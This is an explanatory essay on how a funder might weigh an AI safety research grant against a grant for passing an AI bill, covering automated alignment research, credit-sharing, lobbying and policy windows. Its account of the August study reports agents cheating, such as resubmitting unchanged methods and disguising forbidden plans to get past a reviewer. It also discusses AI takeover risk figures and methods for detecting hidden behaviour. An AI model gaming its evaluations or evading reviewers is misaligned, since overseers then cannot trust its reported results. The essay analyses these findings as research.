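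The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents cost about $170 for 8.6 hours, plus the computing for training, and a person costs $1,200 for eight hours.

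The comparison overstates Claude's advantage over human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 percent on average. But the 85 percent is for the best of many attempts, more than 150 in one run, and the 20 percent is an average of proposals that nobody could improve after seeing results. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the result as a direct contest, and they note that the strongest researchers at the leading companies may not have taken part.

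They also tried an arrangement closer to what a company would want, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. This closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, so some of the gain may not extend to behaviour that the audit doesn't test.

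### Where the machines still fall short

All of this depended on having a score to improve, which agents lack when a fault is so new or rare that no benchmark for it exists. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that are easy to measure, and contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. The problem studied under the research grant is much closer to the second kind.

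Agents have done badly on more open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged that they made no substantial progress towards an answer. Those authors knew the subject better than any other reviewer, though they may have been hard on approaches that differed from theirs. The sample of two papers is also very small.

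OpenAI's figures also show agents doing a lot of work under close direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not whether agents could replace three researchers. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

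OpenAI's next target is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work on both capabilities and alignment under human supervision. This is a company's goal for its own product and could easily slip. But a grant made now could still be running at that date, since two years of research starting in January 2027 would end about nine months later.

### Work that loses value

Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough idea of how much the arrival of many machine researchers would reduce the benefit of present work. In the model, a project brings the solution forward by the project's size divided by the annual effort on the problem when it is solved. Suppose the research grant pays for six researcher-years and twenty other people work on the same problem. If the effort is still at that level when the problem is solved, the grant brings the solution forward by nearly four months. If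 machines raise the effort to the equivalent of 2,000 people before the problem is solved, the same six researcher-years bring the solution forward by about one day.

Even an uncertain prospect of AI doing the research reduces the time a grant can be expected to save. Suppose a grant would produce a method at the end of 2027, and without it another human group would produce one at the end of 2031. The grant would save four years. If there is also an even chance that AI would find the method at the end of 2028, the grant would save one year in half the cases and four in the rest, so the expected gain falls to two and a half years.

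Work that resembles the August study should lose the most value. A grant to make small models less sycophantic on public benchmarks is already hard to justify as research that nobody else would do, because Anthropic has published its agents' software for anyone to use. Whether a funder should delay such a project depends partly on when the result is needed. Machines that can do alignment research will probably speed up the rest of AI research too, which could bring the critical period closer. In that case, getting a result even slightly earlier might mean having it when it is needed.

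### Work that gains value

As machines take over some tasks, OpenAI expects the tasks they can't do to become the bottlenecks. One such task is building the tests that machines use to decide what to improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the results didn't generalise, so the tests have to be varied as well as accurate. If a reliable test for hidden behaviour takes a year to build, a team that finishes it before automated researchers are available could save them most of that year on every method they develop with it.

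Checking what AI agents produce may be even more important. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could make systematic errors in these judgements that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. A developer could then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. If the research failed outright, the developer would at least know that it had no solution.

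In the August study, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even though the tasks were easy to score. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score, but some copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a future system might. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully improve themselves.

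AI agents may not need people to tell them what to try. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. People may still be useful for judging a method's purpose and checking its results after they are no longer needed to suggest methods. People may not always be needed to write tests, either. One project Chen and colleagues recommend is a tool that would automatically turn a few examples of a new fault into an evaluation.

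Older human research also helped, because the agents read it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique, and on power-seeking most used DPO, a training method from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. That was a single run, so the size of the drop means little. AlphaFold is a stronger example, because DeepMind trained it on the structures that biologists had spent decades depositing in the Protein Data Bank. A system like this may make the next structure that biologists determine less valuable, even though it depends on all the earlier ones.

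Before paying for the research, a funder could ask the researchers which parts of the project an automated system could do within two years if it had a good benchmark. If the answer is nearly all of them, it may be better to fund the benchmark. For the project on hidden behaviour, the benchmark might be a varied set of models with planted secrets. The researchers would keep some of these models unpublished, so that they could test whether a detector built by an automated system works generally or only on the published ones.

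## How much of a vote or a discovery can one grant claim?

The team funded to work on the bill won't be the only group supporting it, and other groups may be working on the research grant's problem. Because a bill either passes or fails, most contributions don't change the result, and a few decide it. Research usually builds on earlier work, since one group can improve on another's partial result, but two groups can also duplicate each other's work.

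Suppose three organisations work to pass a law. One drafts the text, one persuades a committee chair, and one wins over companies that would have blocked the bill. The bill would fail if any one of them were missing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 percent, and the total is 300 percent. Now suppose two research teams would each have found the same method in the same month. If either team were missing, the other would still find it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the world has a new method.

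Neither sum contains a mistake. Each score compares the world with and without one participant while the others carry on, so the scores need not add up to the participants' combined effect. A funder who pays for all three organisations should score them as a single grant, compare it with a world in which none of them acts, and count one law.

### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. Imagine the participants joining one at a time in a random order. Each gets credit for whatever the group's result gains when they join, and a participant's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

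Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

Here *v* is what a given group could achieve without the rest. For the law, nothing happens until the last organisation joins. Each organisation is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. For the method, the first team to join brings the whole benefit. Each team is first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the credit.

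In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) recommends that people trying to do good maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, twenty people can each either join a shared project worth 100, which needs all of them, or run a project worth 10 alone. Anyone who expects the others to join sees a counterfactual impact of 100 from joining and 10 from working alone. But if they all join, they produce 100 in total, when working alone would have produced 200. The Shapley values are 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so they favour the better choice. Several foundations could make the same mistake if each paid for a necessary part of a campaign without adding up the total cost.

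But if nineteen people have already joined and can't leave, the twentieth should join too. Toby Ord made this objection in a comment quoted in Sempere's *Shapley Values II* (2020). Ord would use Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still open, and treat everyone else's as fixed. Sempere replies that a funder who always treats others' commitments as fixed is easy to manipulate, because anyone can commit early to a favourite project and wait for the funder to complete it. That is a good reason for foundations that deal with each other every year to agree on how to divide costs. The risk of manipulation matters much less to a funder making a single decision about a bill whose other supporters have already hired their staff.

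Ord also pointed to the philosopher Derek Parfit's rescue cases. In one of them, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred miners. If you are one of the four and you leave, a fifth person will take your place, and you can save ten other people by yourself. Leaving saves 110 people instead of 100, even though splitting the credit equally would give you 25 lives for staying and only ten for leaving.

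Sempere shows that a fuller calculation, which includes the fifth person and what you could do elsewhere, gets this right. Your Shapley value is then 26 if you stay and 28 if you go. The difference of two is the ten extra lives divided among five people. In general, if the values of all the smaller groups stay fixed, your Shapley value changes by the change in the total divided by the number of participants. This calculation therefore ranks your options as the plain counterfactual does, but takes much more work. A careless version would lead a funder to pay for a second copy of a method and claim half the credit.

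Shapley shares also depend on whom the funder counts. The three organisations get a third each only because the example leaves out the bill's sponsor, the committee chair and the president. If the funder includes those three as necessary participants, each organisation's share falls to a sixth, though its work is the same. If one organisation then splits into two, both of them necessary, the two together get two sevenths. Sempere acknowledges this incentive to split. He also notes that shares become hard to compare when one field needs four participants and another needs a hundred. Laws and research results may differ in this way.

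The plain counterfactual is the better measure for choosing between the bill grant and the research grant. Shapley values are more useful for dividing costs among funders who are still negotiating, or for checking that funders don't each claim full credit for the same law in their annual reports.

### The chance of being decisive

Before a vote, a funder doesn't know which contributions will be necessary. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and a team it funds is sure to win over one senator. That vote matters only if the bill would otherwise get exactly 59. If the chance of this is 5 percent, the team raises the chance of passage by five percentage points. If the team has only an even chance of persuading the senator, it raises the chance of passage by two and a half points.

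Uncertainty also shrinks the contrast between the law and the method. Suppose one of the three organisations is sure to do its part, but the other two each have an independent 50 percent chance of doing theirs. The first organisation then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a law, rather than 100. If two research teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding a method, together they have a 75 percent chance, so the second team adds 25 points rather than zero.

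Evaluators of real campaigns estimate the chance of success with and without the grant and subtract. Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn describe one method in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*. An evaluator scores nine conditions from 1 to 5, once as they stand and once as the campaign is expected to leave them. The conditions fall into three stages:

- **Reaching the agenda:** working institutions, an open policy window and a feasible solution.
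- **Adoption:** a flexible plan, strong leaders, influential allies, public support and powerful insiders.
- **Implementation:** an institution that is willing and able to carry out the policy.

The evaluator averages the scores within each stage to estimate its chance of success, then multiplies the chances for the stages that the campaign still has to get through. The rise in the overall chance is the campaign's contribution, and

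return = benefit of the policy × rise in probability ÷ cost of the campaign

The Western Energy Project used this method for a campaign to limit oil shale leasing on 2.5 million acres of public land, when its funders thought they had only a few months to act. It estimated that its involvement raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, from about 20% to about 50%. If the limits had been worth $100 million and the campaign had cost $3 million, the return would have been $10 per dollar. If its involvement had raised the chance by only three points, the return would have been $1 per dollar.

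That rise is the hardest number to check. Huttner and colleagues helped design the method, and they give examples of its use but don't test whether campaigns rated at one in two succeed half the time. The method also has a gap for the bill grant, because the policy window counts only towards reaching the agenda, and evaluators leave that stage out for a bill that is already there. The team could therefore get the same score in the first week of a session as in the last, so a funder would have to estimate separately the chance that Congress votes in time.

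### What lobbying does to the odds

Studies of corporate lobbying suggest that a 30-point rise is unusually large. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015) modelled how companies' spending changed each policy's chance of enactment, using data on all federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress. The average change was only 0.05 percentage points, according to Kang's slides, *Lobbying for Power*, partly because companies on opposite sides cancelled each other out. Energy companies still earned an average return of over 130 percent on their lobbying because so much money was at stake.

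Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a much larger effect for the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that they compared the bill's odds of passing in a prediction market with share prices to see which companies investors expected to gain or lose. They then estimated how those companies' lobbying had affected the bill. In total, the lobbying cut its chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, according to UC Santa Barbara, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage.

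By that estimate, one percentage point was worth about $4.6 billion, so even Kang's average change would have been worth about $230 million on this bill. A grant can therefore be an excellent buy even if it almost certainly changes nothing. But a funder who estimates one point instead of a tenth of a point multiplies the grant's estimated value by ten, often with little evidence for either figure.

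Companies that expected to lose from Waxman–Markey also lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. If the same is true for AI, a team trying to pass a frontier-AI law that the industry opposes should expect to get less for its money than the industry does. These studies cover companies, though, and a small non-profit may have more credibility with legislators or far less access to them. Extra lobbying also brought diminishing returns, so it matters how many groups already work on the bill.

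There is less evidence on philanthropy. In 2013, GiveWell asked several experts, including the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy researcher Mark Schmitt, for systematic research on the returns to policy grants. It concluded that it was unlikely to find any.

### Judging the organisation over many attempts

Teles and Schmitt doubt that a funder can score a single campaign. In their 2011 article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, they compare two large American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform won in 2010 after decades of work. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions had many of the same advantages, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mostly luck. Most campaigns fail, no organisation wins by itself, and a tactic that worked once may stop working when opponents learn to counter it.

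They advise spreading money over many bets, judging the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and evaluating advocates instead of campaigns. They look for "strategic capacity" in advocates, meaning the ability to notice political changes, understand opponents and adapt.

One result reveals little about how good a policy team is. Suppose a good team raises a bill's chance of passing from 5 to 15 percent and a poor team leaves it at 5. A funder starts out thinking a team is equally likely to be good or poor. If the team's bill fails, the funder should lower the probability that the team is good only slightly, from 50 to 47 percent. Ten failures in a row would lower it to about 25 percent. Few AI policy teams will get ten comparable attempts before the critical period.

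Their argument also implies that a funder scoring a single window should count the team's possible work in the next one. Suppose the bill grant adds three percentage points to the chance of passage this session, and there is a 60 percent chance that the team stays together until another window opens. The team would then add five points to the chance of a similar bill passing, while a new team would add two without the grant. The grant therefore adds an expected 1.8 points in the second window (60 percent of the three-point difference), for a total of 4.8. That total is too high if the critical period might come before the second window, or if the first bill's success would make the second unnecessary.

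This reasoning can also excuse any failure, since a team can always claim to have built capacity. Teles and Schmitt suggest finding out whom others in the field trust and listen to, but they admit that rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous. Huttner and colleagues reply that experts' intuitions are also unreliable in a setting as irregular as politics. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people develop good intuition through long practice in settings where patterns repeat. An advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign, for example, may think publicity will work everywhere.

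A written score can help even if its absolute value is wrong. While tracking its nine conditions, the Western Energy Project noticed that it was trying to win over insiders who lacked the authority to make the change it wanted. A funder comparing policy with research also needs a number, even if it knows the advocates well. Its judgement of the team can inform that number, and giving a wide range is more honest than giving a single figure.

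### Can someone else do the job?

Sometimes a grant's results depend on one person, and the funder then needs to know how quickly someone else could do that person's work. Sempere imagines a post worth 100 and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another would take the job. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. With seven, the values are 87.5 and 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six.)

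Real replacements take time to find and may be worse or better. A rough estimate of what a departure costs is

loss = value of the work missed while the post is empty + (drop in quality × time left after that)

Suppose a legislative drafter leaves with twenty weeks of the session remaining. The team hires a replacement after five weeks, and that person is 80 percent as useful. The team loses five weeks' work and a fifth of the other fifteen, or eight weeks in all. If the committee rewrites the bill while the post is empty, the team could lose nearly all the value the drafter would have added.

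Suppose the research grant's lead researcher leaves at the start and the team needs a year to find someone equally good. The project can finish a year late, but a legislative session can't. If no other group produces the method first, and the critical period has a 10 percent chance of beginning in that year, the delay reduces the method's protective value by about a tenth. So losing a drafter may hurt a grant more than losing a researcher, even if the drafter takes weeks to replace and the researcher takes a year.

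Congress employs its own lawyers to turn members' proposals into bills, so skill at legal wording is seldom the scarce part of the drafter's job. It is harder to find someone who understands frontier models and whose calls legislators' aides return. *The Market for Political Influence* cites research finding that former officials who become lobbyists command a large premium, which disappears when the politicians they are connected to leave office. The premium measures what clients will pay, not how many bills change, but it suggests that much of the value lies in particular relationships. An election can abruptly end those relationships, and a team can't rebuild them in five weeks.

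A research team may find another good engineer within months but have much more trouble replacing the person who came up with the project. The funder could ask how long the last vacancy took to fill and how the second-best candidate compared with the person hired. If the runner-up was nearly as good and is still available, the person hired is replaceable, however talented.

How much credit a grant can claim also depends on where its staff come from. Sempere's applicants are idle, but a grant that hires a researcher away from another safety team gets credit only for the difference in value between the two jobs, after allowing for whoever fills the old one. Departures can be a benefit for the same reason. Teles and Schmitt describe advocacy groups that train young staff and regularly lose them to more prominent organisations. A funder who looked only at those groups' own results would count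 each departure as a loss, even when the person did more valuable work elsewhere.

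## Can research be prepared now and used when a window opens?

Policy work and research can also depend on each other. Someone can work out a proposal years before any legislature wants it, and a policy team can then use it when a window opens. The economist Milton Friedman made this argument in a 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians need them.

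If he was right, a funder could pay for a proposal now without knowing when the window will open. Three well-known American reforms support his view that it helps to have ideas available, but two of them happened without a sudden crisis.

### Three ideas that waited

For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave broadcasters radio frequencies for free, after hearings on which applicant deserved them. Leo Herzel, a law student, suggested in 1951 that the government sell frequencies instead, and the economist Ronald Coase made the full case in 1959. When Coase presented the proposal to the FCC that year, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke.

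In the early 1980s, Congress let the FCC hand out licences by lottery. Speculators who had no plans to run a telephone network sent in huge numbers of applications and sold the licences they won. By 1993, Congress also wanted to reduce the budget deficit, and budget officials could count the expected income from auctions towards that goal. Congress authorised auctions in that year's budget act, and the FCC held the first in July 1994, raising about $617 million from ten licences for paging services.

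Coase's article was not enough on its own to run that auction. A company may want two neighbouring licences together much more than either one alone, so selling them one at a time can give poor results. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, economists advising telephone companies, proposed keeping the bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. The auction theory they used hardly existed in 1959, when Coase's article came out.

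Tradable pollution permits took 22 years. A government caps total pollution and issues permits that add up to the cap. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that can't. Thomas Crocker described such a scheme in 1966, as did the Canadian economist John Dales in his 1968 book, *Pollution, Property and Prices*. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried limited forms of trading from the 1970s, including one for lead in petrol, so its officials knew how trading worked in practice.

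Two senators, one from each party, sponsored a 1988 report that recommended permits for the pollution that causes acid rain. The politics then changed when George H. W. Bush won the presidency after promising to be an environmentalist, and a senator from coal-mining West Virginia stepped down as majority leader. George Mitchell, who had pushed acid rain bills for years, replaced him. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, helped the White House with the proposal, and Bush signed it into law in November 1990.

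The third idea became law after only three years. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed an agency that would regulate mortgages and credit cards much as an existing agency regulates the safety of toasters. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and two months later Warren joined the panel that oversaw the government's rescue of the banks, which gave her a regular audience in Congress. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, though Congress had exempted most car dealers from the bureau's authority.

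Only the third reform followed the kind of crisis Friedman had in mind. The other two fit Kingdon's broader account of policy windows better, since a budget opened the window for auctions and an election opened it for permits. If the critical period might begin within ten years, a funder can't count on ideas that take 22 or 34 years to become law.

Coase and Dales were fairly replaceable as sources of the two older ideas, since Herzel had published before Coase and Crocker before Dales. The people who turned those ideas into an auction format and a bill may have been harder to replace, because they had to finish while the window was open. These reforms are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how many equally good ideas are still unused.

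### Crises that didn't help

In March 1933, during a national banking crisis, economists at the University of Chicago sent the new Roosevelt administration a plan to make banks hold a dollar in reserve for every dollar in customers' current accounts. Depositors would then have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Congress insured deposits instead. Milton Friedman later championed the Chicago plan, and it was still available during the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress again chose a different response. Economists disagree about whether rejecting the plan was a mistake, because deposit insurance largely stopped bank runs.

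Wide support for an idea may not be enough either. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators from both parties agreed on a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans supported the idea in polls, but in April 2013 the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

A prepared proposal adopted in a crisis can also turn out to be the wrong one. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's blog post on how AI safety advocates could prepare for a crisis, uses the 2008 bank rescue to show how much preparation matters. Treasury officials had written a memo that April on buying bad mortgage assets from banks, and in September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill along those lines. (gabsherm dates the three pages to months before the crisis, apparently confusing the bill with the memo.)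 Congress authorised $700 billion on 3 October. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of bank shares, a quicker way to strengthen the banks. It could do this only because the law was broadly worded.

Sometimes the prepared proposal has little to do with what went wrong. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on a bill about drug prices when news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The version Congress passed in October 1962 left out his main price provisions. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety and an American regulator had already kept it off the market. gabsherm also mentions the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which legislators put together within weeks of the September 11 attacks from existing surveillance proposals that had lacked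 support. A funder who prepares for a crisis should expect people with very different aims to be preparing too.

### What has to be ready besides the idea

The best recent example of preparation is a cybersecurity commission set up by Congress, which published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learnt that hackers had got into government networks through software from SolarWinds. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks that drew heavily on the commission's work, and by gabsherm's account the government carried out roughly 80 percent of the recommendations within five years. The commission had some unusual advantages. Four of its members sat in Congress and could introduce bills themselves, and its staff had written legislative text as well as a report.

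A team outside government needs draft text too, preferably in several versions. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach because it didn't cover unreleased models. A team that had already drafted a clause on internal systems could have offered it to the sponsors immediately.

Legislators will also ask what a proposal costs. Suppose a bill requires audits of new frontier models. If six developers each release four such models a year, and each audit takes three inspectors two months, the agency needs at least twelve full-time inspectors. This estimate depends on how long an audit actually takes, which someone has to find out. If nobody has, opponents will offer their own figure.

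Officials then have to hear about the proposal from someone they trust. gabsherm points out that members of Congress tend to take cues from their own staff before outside experts, and recommends getting to know those staff years ahead. *Our current big stupid*, a forum discussion of how AI safety advocates should prepare for wider public concern, includes advice from volunteers who had done well with policymakers. These volunteers keep in touch informally, send information, and suggest specific actions on upcoming votes and debates. Agencies also need people who understand the subject, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with permits. This readiness can disappear quickly. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of a board that reviewed major cyberattacks while an investigation was under way.

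A stored proposal needs maintenance. The idea may last for decades, but the text needs updating when the relevant law or technology changes, and a contact may leave after the next election. If a funder pays only for the initial report, the idea may be the only part still usable when a window opens.

The most ambitious AI policy proposal prepared in advance is probably Plan A, which a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as a verified deal between the United States and China. The deal would prohibit the very rapid progress that could come from AI systems doing AI research, and would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until around 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a positive vision rather than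 a prediction. More than a dozen supplements explain how to carry out the plan, in much more detail than Coase offered. But critics object that it wouldn't stop researchers from discovering a far more efficient way to train AI, which could undo the delay.

### A usable proposal and an open window

Since a proposal does nothing without a window, and a window may be wasted without a proposal, their probabilities multiply:

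expected value = value of the policy × chance that a window opens in time × chance that a usable proposal is then ready

A window here must mean a real chance of adoption, including enough votes. Suppose the chance of a window is 50 percent and the chance of having a usable proposal is 20 percent, so the policy has a 10 percent chance of happening. Raising the chance of a usable proposal to 30 percent would raise the policy's chance to 15 percent, while raising the chance of a window to 60 percent would raise it only to 12 percent. If both improvements cost the same, the funder should pay for the proposal. If the two starting chances were swapped, it should pay for lobbying instead.

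The longer a proposal stays usable, the more likely it is that a policy window will open in that time. Using the crude estimate of one US window on AI every 3.7 years, extending a proposal's useful life from two years to five raises that chance from 42 to 74 percent, assuming the critical period doesn't come first.

A funder can also support proposals that don't need much of a window. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals a government already has. One of her examples is preparing for cyberattacks on power or water systems, which ministers should want whatever they think of superintelligence. She insists that the second benefit must be genuine. At the same time, she would keep blueprints for stricter rules ready and argue for more interest in safety, though she accepts that no single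 organisation can do all of this.

The research funded by the grant could also be part of a stored proposal. A legislature can require developers to test for hidden behaviour, but the requirement will do little if no test works. If the researchers find a good method before the window opens, the bill team can write it into the bill.

### Is political will now scarcer than research?

People in the field disagree about which of the two factors is lower. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that good safeguards already exist and nobody makes companies use them. By political will, he means how far policymakers have moved through a series of stages. They first learn that serious people worry about AI, then come to share that worry, then act on it, and finally push for safety even when this hurts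 their own interests. He counts about three members of the US Congress at the last stage. CeSIA does advocacy to build this political will, so he tells readers to discount his view.

One of his examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this for years and the US government's AI plan mentions it, but it still isn't mandatory. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris said there is now a list of about 40 measures, none very hard, that would deal with much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about companies' willingness to adopt them. A commenter recalled Shlegeris clarifying that this applied to AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence, but wasn't sure of the details.

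Segerie thinks most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He cites a count of 202.5 full-time researchers to 55.75 advocates in US AI governance, and would like there to be at least as many advocates as researchers. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader who used a language model to search by meaning found 108 that raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie replied that, among the submissions his own tool had tagged for this topic, he found only about nine that discussed extinction or humans losing power altogether.

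To estimate the benefits of political will, he uses figures from Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood Research. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D, a world much like today's, in which perhaps ten people at each company try to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7 percent under an earlier version of Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slower development. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about such an agreement and now puts the risk under Plan A at about 19 percent, so moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points instead of 38.

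These are one researcher's judgements about whole scenarios, and a grant only slightly changes how likely each scenario is. A grant that raised the chance of Plan A replacing Plan D by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the risk by 0.026 percentage points on the newer figures. A research grant that made Plan D safer by the same amount would be just as good, and Segerie doesn't estimate how much research could do there. Part of Plan A's benefit also comes from research, because slower development gives researchers time to finish safety work and companies time to apply it. The estimates are good evidence that Greenblatt considers an agreement very valuable, but they don't establish that another advocate is worth more than another researcher.

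Some replies concern the safeguards themselves. Jonas, a commenter, asked how anyone can know that current methods will work on future models. He expects future systems to keep learning after release, which could make many current tests unreliable, and he worries that advocates might do harm by promoting tests that won't carry over. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, lists many tools that regulators would need but researchers haven't built, including reliable ways to evaluate models and to check how developers use their chips. Kokotajlo went further, telling 80,000 Hours that nobody can really control AI systems even now.

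Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he argues that people would discover that current methods were failing through outside testing and incident reports, and that companies won't volunteer data that could justify restricting them. He adds that if alignment is hard, researchers need more time, which requires political will.

He seems right about incident reporting and DNA screening, which don't depend on a breakthrough in alignment. His argument is much weaker for a rule that lets a developer release a model once it passes a safety test. If the test can't detect what a model hides, such a rule could make officials and the public more confident in a dangerous system.

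The company ratings he cites can support either side. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Anthropic the highest score for risk management, 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59 percent. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points if it were willing to adopt what others already do. The other 41 points would need something no rated company was doing, which might be new research or just more effort.

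Others have argued that proposals are the scarcer input. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Some people in AI governance took this to show that the public had become alarmed and advocates had nothing better to ask for. *Our current big stupid* complains that much of the field works only on what is politically acceptable today, and that few people are planning for a world with much more concern about AI. However, a proposal need not be complete to be usable, because legislators often pass vague laws and leave an agency to work out the details.

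Segerie's own figures suggest that political interest may grow without much extra help. He writes that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles every five and a half months. That rate doesn't fit the totals well, since growing from five members to 40 in more than three years means doubling less than once a year, though growth may have sped up recently. But if interest is growing that quickly anyway, an advocate mostly just makes it arrive sooner, and usable proposals may soon be harder to find than willing legislators. Segerie expects willing legislators to be harder to find, because AI can take over much of the research but can't reach agreement on people's behalf.

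Segerie also rejects the idea that advocates can write their plans and wait. When Jonas raised Friedman's model, Segerie replied that in a crisis, officials pick up plans that already have champions and come from people they trust. The histories of the permits and the consumer agency support this view, as does the commission on cybersecurity.

### Evidence that would help to decide

A funder could start by asking legislators' aides why particular bills failed. In late 2026, Congress had many AI bills and had not agreed on which to pass, which suggests that votes were scarcer than drafts. But the problem with the AI Kill Switch Act was its text. If aides say that their members supported a rule but nobody could tell them what a good audit involves, then research was missing.

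Europe may soon provide better evidence, because the EU gained the power to enforce its duties for the most capable models in August 2026. If developers skip known measures and officials don't penalise them, political will is the problem. If developers do everything the rules require and their models still behave dangerously after passing the tests, the safeguards are not good enough. Researchers can already check the tests that advocates want to mandate by planting faults in models and seeing whether the tests detect them.

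Experiments could also measure what briefings achieve. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing. But officials may respond differently from voters. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' towns ten percentage points more likely to use such letters.

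That result supports Segerie's view that known measures go unused partly because officials haven't heard of them. A funder could pay for a similar trial in state legislatures, giving randomly chosen offices briefings on incident reporting. The effect would probably be smaller than for reminder letters, which are cheap and have no organised opponents. If the briefed offices came to understand the risk but still did no more than the others, the funder should doubt that further briefings would help.

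## When is it better to wait?

A funder who can't tell whether votes or safeguards are scarcer could pay for a trial of briefings this year and hold the main grant until the results come in. By then the funder would know more, but the policy window might have closed. Some work is also useful only if people start it early.

### Reasons to work later or sooner

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out one reason to work later and four to work sooner. The reason to work later is that people see distant problems less clearly than near ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. If she had done those ten years of work later, she could have chosen a better problem.

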